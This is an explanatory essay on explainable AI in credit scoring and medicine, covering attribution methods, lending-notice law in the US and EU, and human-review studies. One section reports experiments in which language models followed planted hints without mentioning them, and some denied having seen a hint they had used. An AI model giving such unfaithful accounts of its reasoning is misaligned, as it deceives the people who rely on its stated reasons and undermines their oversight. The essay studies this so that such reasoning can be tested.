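Ranking individual inputs makes little sense for an X-ray, which may have millions of pixels. A saliency map gives each pixel a number, shown as a colour laid over the image. In the simplest kind, the number is how much the model's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects as the image changes gradually from a blank baseline image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output back through the layers of the network, dividing it among the pixels.

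### Repeating the explanation with another method

The main alternative to SHAP for ranking inputs is LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a case, scores them with the complex model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

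The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. The data from COMPAS, the reoffending score, had only seven inputs, but for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those inputs ran in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its position for fewer than 10% of the top words.

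Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the lending formula, the score changes by 2 points per thousand euros of income and 3 per thousand of debt, so a method that measures slopes ranks debt first. SHAP with the average approved applicant as its baseline ranks income first. Both rankings are correct, and an overseer who knows what each method measures can choose the one that fits her question. The gradient methods in Krishna's study showed a similar split. The two that measure slopes agreed closely with each other, as did the two that also account for the input's value, but the two pairs disagreed.

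The practitioners mostly had no such reasoning. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement and the version of SHAP was one of the options, they chose it two-thirds of the time. Overall, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that the participant didn't know what to do. If a firm's analysts settle disagreements this way, an overseer gains little from hearing that they used several methods.

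Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence that they are faithful. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But both methods alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes, so they could easily share the same errors. Repeating an explanation is therefore more useful for showing that something needs investigating than for confirming that the explanation is faithful.

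### Changing the named input and scoring again

A more direct test is to change the input that the explanation gives as the reason and run the model again. If the lender attributes the applicant's low score to debt, the overseer lowers her debt and sees whether her score rises. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows why this test isn't redundant, even though SHAP has already re-scored many combinations of inputs.

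Their theorem covers any method that meets two conditions:

1. Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the baseline.
2. Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate part for each input, each input's contribution comes from its own part alone.

The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients if the model could belong to a moderately rich class, meaning one flexible enough to bend between the person and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. Contributions can then be no better than random guessing as a guide to how the model behaves.

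Two models can produce the same contributions for an applicant but respond differently to a small change in her income. In the lending formula, an income of 30 is worth 60 points and an income of 40 is worth 80. Suppose another model gives the same points for those two incomes but only 50 points for an income of 33. Compared with the average applicant, whose income is 40, both models produce contributions of −20 for income and −30 for debt. But if the applicant's income rises from 30 to 33, her score rises by 6 points under the original formula and falls by 10 under the other model. The income contribution depends on the points at 30 and 40, so it doesn't answer the applicant's question about what happens just above her own income.

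Despite the theorem, SHAP can be informative when the overseer already knows something about the model. If she knows that it is a straight line, the contribution and the baseline together give her the slope. If she knows that more income never lowers the score, she can at least rule out the perverse case. But she can't take the contributions alone as proof of how an unfamiliar model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which can outperform many methods that are more complex. To find out whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant, the overseer should rerun the model on the application with that income.

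Blattner, Stark and colleagues used this kind of test to evaluate tools that lenders can buy or download. Five companies and four open-source programs each named four inputs that drove the refusal of each of 3,000 credit card applicants, whom the researchers' model had given a default probability above 10%. The researchers then ran two tests:

1. They found another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would accept that "nearest neighbour". If the four inputs explain the refusal, it should rarely do so.
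2. They changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the predicted default probability fell.

For the more complex models, the average results were as follows:

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Nearest neighbours accepted | Change in predicted default probability (percentage points) | Rejected applicants who would now be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
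| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

So four inputs chosen by LIME were hardly better than four chosen at random. SHAP did much better, but two other tools that used it ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could list a fact in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. For one of these tools, the model accepted 24% of the nearest neighbours. A lender could buy a respected method and get misleading reasons from it because of one setting, and nobody would notice without a test like this.

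SHAP's good result in the nearest-neighbour test shows that the inputs it named identify people the model refuses, but not that those inputs caused the refusal, because applicants who match on four bad characteristics probably share others. Changing the inputs comes closer to testing the cause, and even with the best tools, this moved only 13% of applicants below the threshold. Complex models spread their weight over hundreds of related inputs. If the model uses late payments at 30, 60 and 90 days, changing one of them makes little difference while the others still count against the applicant. An overseer should therefore also change related inputs together before concluding that a reason is false.

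The size of the change also matters. In the lending formula, raising the applicant's income by 10 adds 20 points and cutting her debt by 10 adds 30. But income has the larger effect when each is moved to the average for approved applicants, adding 60 points compared with 36 for debt. The test, like the explanation, depends on the comparison chosen, so the overseer should use realistic changes and report them with the result.

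The tools that did well in these tests also tended to identify the same inputs, especially once the researchers grouped related ones. All the successful tools ranked inputs by positive SHAP values, so their agreement is not very surprising, even though it sounds more reassuring than Krishna's findings. The researchers also had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with chance.

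### Trying the method on a model whose workings are known

An overseer can supply that missing record by building a model herself, or by choosing its training data so that she knows what it must have learned, and then applying the explanation method to it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For one group of models, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so that it helped distinguish the two. For a second group they put it on half of each, which made it useless, and they trained a third group without watermarks.

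The models that could use the watermark as a clue did use it. Their accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer informative. A good explanation method should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more for these models than for the others.

None of the five methods they tested did so. All of them highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the photograph, even for models trained without any watermarked photographs. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, but its usefulness as a clue explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that uses no information about the model.

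This result casts doubt on even the most modest use of saliency maps in medicine, which is to catch a model that relies on the wrong thing. If a map highlights the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the model may have learned to recognise the hospital, or the map may simply respond to crisp white letters. The experiment tested five methods on one type of network, using images of pets, so it doesn't prove that every medical map fails. A hospital can easily test whether the model relies on the label by covering it, running the model again and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

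Explanations of decisions made from tables of numbers have a related problem. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out that many methods give importance to inputs that have no relationship with the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to use age to interpret the reading.

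As an invented example, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model's score is the amount by which the reading exceeds normal. A patient of 80 with a reading of 145 scores 5. The baseline patient, aged 50 with a reading of 130, also scores 5. SHAP attributes +15 points to the older patient's reading and −15 to her age. A doctor could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease, even though old and young patients are equally likely to have it.

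The explanation correctly reports the model's arithmetic, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model uses age. It misleads someone who wants to judge whether the model has learned sensible medicine, though explanation software is often advertised for that purpose. Re-scoring won't expose the problem, because changing the patient's age does change the score. Haufe and colleagues show that LIME, Integrated Gradients, the usual versions of SHAP and counterfactuals have this problem, and that even a simple formula can be misread in the same way. The overseer therefore has to look at the data as well as the model. If age is unrelated to the disease but gets a large contribution, she should ask which other input it corrects.

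### Reasons written by language models

Language models can produce an explanation without these methods. Suppose a public agency asks a model whether to grant a benefit, and the model writes a paragraph of reasons followed by a recommendation. The paragraph of reasons is known as a chain of thought. The model generates it word by word, like any other text, and it may not match what determined the recommendation, even though it reads like a record of how the model decided.

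Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning matches what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier work in which some models even denied having seen a hint that they had demonstrably used.

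Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also notes. A long calculation may need every written step. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep producing reasons for it. Many benefit and loan decisions probably resemble the easier questions, since a model could form a recommendation from the file before writing any reasoning. That is a guess, so an agency should test its own cases.

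The agency can test the model's explanation by changing the input it names, much as a lender would. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought and check whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. If the model recommends refusing the benefit because the claimant's savings are too high, the agency lowers the savings in the file and runs the model again. It should also change facts missing from the explanation, such as the claimant's name or nationality, because the hint experiments show that the stated reasons can omit an influence. Since a language model may answer the same question differently between runs, the agency should repeat each version several times before it attributes a difference to the change.

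## Giving reasons to the person affected

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to a person whom the lender refused. To correct wrong data, she needs to see the values the model used. To contest the decision, she needs to know how those values affected it and who can reverse it. To change something about her finances and reapply with any confidence, she needs to know how large a change would be enough.

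### One refusal, from score to correction

Larkfield refused the applicant because the model estimated her probability of default at 27%, above the 20% threshold. To choose which reasons to give her, Larkfield compares her with the average approved applicant, whose figures are invented for this example.

| Input | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Effect on her sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.75 |
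| Share of income that goes to debt | 40% | 25% | 2 × 0.15 = +0.30 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 4 | −0.1 × (−1) = +0.10 |

Larkfield sends her a notice with the two largest: "missed payments in the past two years" and "share of income that goes to debt". Both reasons are accurate. She missed one payment last year, so the first reason looks right to her. She doesn't suspect that the credit bureau has added a payment missed by another customer with the same name. If Larkfield had written "two missed payments", she would probably have noticed the mistake.

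She might instead treat the second reason as advice. If she cut her debt payments from 40% of her income to 30%, her default probability would fall only to 23%, and Larkfield would refuse her again. She would have to cut them to about 20%. She can't work this out from the notice, because it ranks the reasons without showing how far she is from the threshold. She also can't tell whether Larkfield will still be using the same model and threshold when she reapplies.

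Suppose she asks for her data, finds the second missed payment and disputes it. The bureau deletes it, Larkfield runs the model again, her probability drops to 18%, and she gets the loan. The bureau's correction matters because if Larkfield only overrode the refusal, the next lender would still see two missed payments.

If both missed payments had been hers, she would have had no error to correct, but she could still have contested the decision. She might have missed them during a month in hospital and paid on time ever since. The model has no input for that, so she would have needed to reach a person with the authority to take it into account.

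### What US lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which dates from the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or tell her how to get them. The reasons in this notice, which lenders call an adverse action notice, must be the principal ones, and official commentary on Regulation B requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

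The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces these rules against many lenders, issued two circulars on how they apply to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it took the position that a lender can't excuse missing or inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. The second, from 2023, covered the CFPB's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary by a trade association of community banks, reports that lenders may not rely on the checklist if it does not reflect the actual reason. For example, if a model lowers applicants' scores because of where they shop, the lender can't tick "insufficient income" as the closest match.

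The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, maintains that these lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

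The statute and the regulation impose the duty, so a lender with an opaque model still owes its applicants accurate reasons. But the lender no longer has the CFPB's detailed account of what accuracy requires, and applicants may have to rely more on private lawsuits to enforce the duty.

Four months before the withdrawal, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported what examiners found when they checked lenders' compliance. It describes car lenders whose credit scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked that their procedure for choosing the stated reasons produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate that procedure, and the lenders responded with new policies and reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication.

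The examiners found that nobody at the lenders had established that the notices were right, but they did not report that the notices were wrong. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders or give their number, so readers can't tell how common the problem is. The experiments on explanation software are still a good reason to take it seriously, because a single wrong setting led one tool to list facts in an applicant's favour as reasons for refusing her. The findings may be a poor guide to current enforcement, because the CFPB released them on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes.

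### Explanations and human review in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits firms from making a significant decision about someone solely by automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have settled much of the argument about whether Article 15 also gives people a right to an explanation.

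The first case concerned who has to explain a decision. A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

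In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation because it would not be the decision-maker, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. Scoring by the agency in this case, SCHUFA, was therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 covered it, and the CJEU left it to the German court to check whether German law provided one.

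The ruling's reach depends on what lenders do with a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. If an agency's customers treat its score as one factor among several, the agency could try to argue that its scores are not decisions. Larkfield can't make that argument, because it buys facts from the credit bureau and calculates the probability itself.

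The second ruling concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, had assessed her as not creditworthy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not adequately explained its assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision did not act, and she went to court again. According to the Viennese court that then heard the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it plainly did not describe the profile that had led to the refusal.

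The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

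That is a counterfactual explanation, and Larkfield could easily provide one: "We would have approved your application if you had missed one payment instead of two." This would have helped the applicant much more than the notice did, because it includes both the number of missed payments on file and the change that would have been enough for approval. But Larkfield could instead tell her, "We would have approved you after seven years in your job", which is equally true and would not have revealed the mistake.

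An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including its formula and a list of other people's scores, so that the customer could verify what it told her. The CJEU did not give her a general right to this material. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. A country can't settle the matter in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally prevail. This is a sensible compromise, but the customer often can't check an explanation herself and depends on the authority having the skill to run the kind of tests that examiners asked the American car lenders to run.

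These rights mainly cover decisions made solely by automated means, so they may not apply to a lender whose staff genuinely review each case. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in this respect. It covers any decision an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

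It is less clear when people can start using this right. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide to the 2026 amendments, confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, but the postponed duties for high-risk systems such as Larkfield's begin only in December 2027. Article 86 is not one of the technical duties the amendments were meant to delay. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it is postponed too, though a cautious lender would prepare its explanations now.

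For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive makes it largely irrelevant how much a human contributed to the decision. Article 18(8), reproduced on the legal website LawPlayer, applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). From that date, Larkfield's applicant could bring up her month in hospital and expect a person to consider it, even if a loan officer had signed the original refusal.

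### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got it and on what terms. That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most of what they acquire during a marriage. He blamed the algorithm, which a customer service agent had been unable to explain. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", as PaymentsJournal records.

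Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made cardholders wait six months before appealing. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation, which it describes in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

The investigators examined whether Goldman Sachs discriminated against women. They read thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and looked for any policy that set lower limits for women. They also analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, submitted between the launch and the first complaints, using regression, a statistical method that compares people while holding other recorded characteristics equal. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no evidence of intentional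 discrimination or of neutral rules with an unlawful unequal effect.

The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. The bank could name the factors behind each decision, such as income, debts, missed payments and credit score, and none was an unlawful ground. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage or because one held several cards and the other only one.

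The bank did much worse on transparency. It could explain its decisions to a regulator but hadn't explained them to customers, and the New York State Department of Financial Services concluded that this caused avoidable confusion. Federal law required lenders to give reasons only when they denied credit, so a woman approved with a very low limit had no right to know why it was low.

The investigation's regression showed how the bank treated women compared with men who had similar records, but it could not explain why either wife's limit was low. The individual reasons did explain the complainants' results. They were not grounds for clearing the bank, however, because they could have been just as accurate and lawful if the regression had found discrimination.

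Because the regression held credit characteristics equal, it also couldn't test whether those characteristics were fair to women. If couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, for instance, wives will have thinner credit histories, and a model that treats equal histories equally will still give them lower limits. The regulator acknowledged that lawful inputs can carry past discrimination into current scores, and it didn't present its result as proof that access to credit was equal. The report also contains no estimates or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how large a gap the analysis might have missed.

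### Patterns that no recipient can see

In its trial month, Larkfield would have refused 120 people in group A and 180 in group B by applying the same formula to everyone. Suppose it had sent all 300 an accurate notice, and a woman in group B read that her short time in her job counted against her. It would have counted equally against someone in group A. But her notice would not show how the formula affects group B as a whole. If local employers started hiring people from that group only recently, many of its members will have short job histories, and the formula will refuse more of them, including people who would have repaid.

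If all 300 people compared their notices, they would find that 60% of them belonged to group B. But to know that this was disproportionate, they would need to know that group B made up only 40% of applicants. To compare how often Larkfield refused good borrowers in each group, they would also need the repayment results from the trial month.

The CFPB found such patterns among credit card lenders, according to the same report that criticised the car lenders' notices. Its examiners found disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants by analysing the lenders' decisions and prices statistically, not by reading notices, and better notices would not have changed those outcomes. The CFPB has since changed its credit rules, removing in 2026 the effects test, which covered neutral rules with unequal effects.

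A defender of notices can reply that statistics also miss some errors. Larkfield's applicant was in the band from 20% to 40%, where the model's predictions matched the defaults exactly, so an analyst would have seen nothing wrong. If wrong entries were equally common in the records the model learned from, its predictions would already allow for them on average, and it could stay well calibrated while scoring particular people on somebody else's missed payments. The applicant may be the only person able to notice the error, since she knows how many payments she missed.

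This reply is strong because serious errors are not rare. The New York regulator cites a 2013 study in which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, about 50 of Larkfield's 1,000 applicants would have such an error, and neither of its tables of results would identify any of them. The figure is old and from the United States, so it is only a rough guide.

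But the reply depends on people using their notices, and figures on how many do are hard to find. The Apple Card offers some indirect evidence. In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs began inviting rejected applicants to join a programme called Path to Apple Card, which gave them step-by-step instructions such as paying on time and reducing card debt. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them, about 7%, had been approved. Nearly a third of applicants in the programme were on track for approval within weeks.

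Tens of thousands of people will act on reasons when a lender gives them clear steps and promises approval at the end. An ordinary notice offers neither, so these numbers probably overstate how many people would act on one. The New York State Department of Financial Services also doesn't report how many people received an invitation, or how many would have improved their credit anyway. And the programme helped people change their finances, which is different from helping them find errors or contest a decision.

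Contesting a decision can take years of persistence. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the German authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Austrian customer won in 2019 and was still trying to get her explanation in 2025. Almost everyone who complained to the New York regulator did so because their past experience with credit had led them to expect better, and they generally had good access to credit elsewhere. People who are used to refusals may be less likely to suspect a mistake, even though a wrong entry could harm them more.

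Larkfield therefore shouldn't take silence from refused applicants as a sign that its files are accurate. It can record how many of them ask for their data, how many dispute an entry and how many turn out to be right. It can also put the actual values in every notice, such as "two missed payments" rather than "missed payments", so that recipients can spot mistakes without first requesting their data.

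## Using explanations to help a human reviewer

A refused applicant can dispute a wrong entry only after the lender has refused her. Many rules therefore put a person between the model and the decision, and expect an explanation of the output to help that person catch errors in time. Suppose a Larkfield loan officer looks at every application after the model has scored it. Her review will improve the decisions only if three things are true:

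1. She has information that the model lacks. She might see a letter about a month in hospital, or notice that a missed payment carries another customer's date of birth. If she sees only the three inputs to the formula, she can do little except weigh them less consistently than the formula does.
2. She can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. She has the time to look and the authority to overrule the model.

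The second condition is more demanding than it sounds, because Larkfield makes money on reversed refusals only if more than 80% of the applicants she approves repay. In the trial month, 70% of applicants with a predicted default probability between 20% and 40% repaid. If she reversed refusals in that band at random, most of those applicants would repay, but Larkfield would still lose an average of €125 per reversal.

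The third condition often fails because of how the organisation runs. The EDPS describes an algorithm used in Poland from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

A reviewer also has to want to catch errors. The EDPS reports a 2025 study by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

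An explanation can help only with the first two conditions, by pointing the officer to an entry worth checking or showing her that the model's reasons make no sense. It can't give her time, authority or motivation.

### How reviewers respond to wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

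Automation bias is hard to detect from how often people agree with a system. Spanish police use a system called Viogén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and the EDPS cites an audit in which officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate may reflect rubber-stamping, but officers would also agree in 95% of cases if the system were right 95% of the time and they corrected every mistake. Automation bias is easier to detect from how reviewers respond to outputs that are known to be wrong.

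Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of those facts or all eight, and participants saw either its whole formula or only its prediction. Both versions of the model made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

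The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the first experiment, those who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with cheaper apartments gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

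Seeing a formula with two inputs helped people predict what the model would do. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have made them more accurate, they followed it no more closely than people who couldn't see the formula. This weakens the case for using interpretable models mainly to help reviewers catch mistakes. However, the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to examine the predictions carefully.

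Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations make people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the systems in those experiments were much more accurate than the people using them. Anything that made people agree with the system more would therefore raise their accuracy, but the system alone would have been more accurate still. The researchers instead chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They recruited 1,626 online workers and paid bonuses for accuracy.

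On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. People who saw the system's answer and how confident it was did better than either, at 89%. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations written by an expert gave no significant improvement either.

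For the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancel out in the average, so an overseer who measured only overall accuracy would see no change, even though the explanations had made reviewers worse at catching the system's errors.

### Clinicians with a biased model

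Doctors know more about chest X-rays than online workers know about apartments, so they might make better use of an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases unaided, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

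According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. In these cases, the model's explanation was a heatmap that highlighted irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density. Clinicians who understood the heatmap therefore had a clear warning that the model was relying on the wrong features.

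| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it worse. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not help clinicians recognise biased models is therefore slightly too strong. The experiment doesn't prove that the heatmaps are useless, though a hospital can't rely on them.

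Based on the estimates in the table, clinicians using the model with heatmaps would gain overall if its predictions were biased in fewer than about a third of their cases. If those cases were all patients over 80, that group would bear the whole loss.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with a system did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. When people were more accurate than the system, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. All of these experiments are several years old, and reviewers today often face more accurate models, whose errors are rarer but probably no easier to notice.

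### When explanations help

Some experiments do report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes one, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In those cases, an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would also improve their accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations persuade than that they help reviewers catch errors.

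When researchers separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation, they often find that the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured whether people liked or trusted an explanation, which is weak evidence of whether they used it well.

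The results for book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are more encouraging. When the system was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed obvious mistakes early on and relied on the system less afterwards. Unlike a loan officer, they also learned after every review whether they had been right.

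The EDPS cites two further studies that seem to conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and a correct answer earns money. But in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple explanations of wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

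The two findings are compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether the reviewer can check it against something else. A clinician who reads that a drug suits a patient because of her poor sleep learns why the model chose it, but has no quick way to find out whether it will work. A Larkfield officer who reads "two missed payments" can open the bureau's file and look at the names on them. The explanation helps her because it replaces a vague question about creditworthiness with a factual one she can answer in two minutes. Reading that the applicant's short time in her job counted against her would help the officer much less if the three years on file are correct and the doubt is about whether they should matter.

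### Human review as cover for a flawed system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend it. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. His argument has three steps:

1. These policies let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
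2. The great majority of research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. So the condition makes a faulty algorithm acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can also shift the blame for its errors onto the junior employee who approved them.

The third step is persuasive. Suppose Larkfield's model refuses good borrowers in group B far more often than those in group A. Loan officers see one file at a time, so they can't notice the difference or correct it. If someone objects to the difference, a manager could offer the reassurance that an officer reviews every case, but that review wouldn't fix the problem.

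The second step needs a qualification, because catching a model's errors is only one reason to have a reviewer. Green himself describes why officials need discretion to respond to people's circumstances, and someone has to listen when an applicant explains that she missed two payments while in hospital. The experiments on wrong outputs show that an organisation shouldn't present such a reviewer as protection against a bad model, but they don't show that people are bad at responding to applicants' circumstances.

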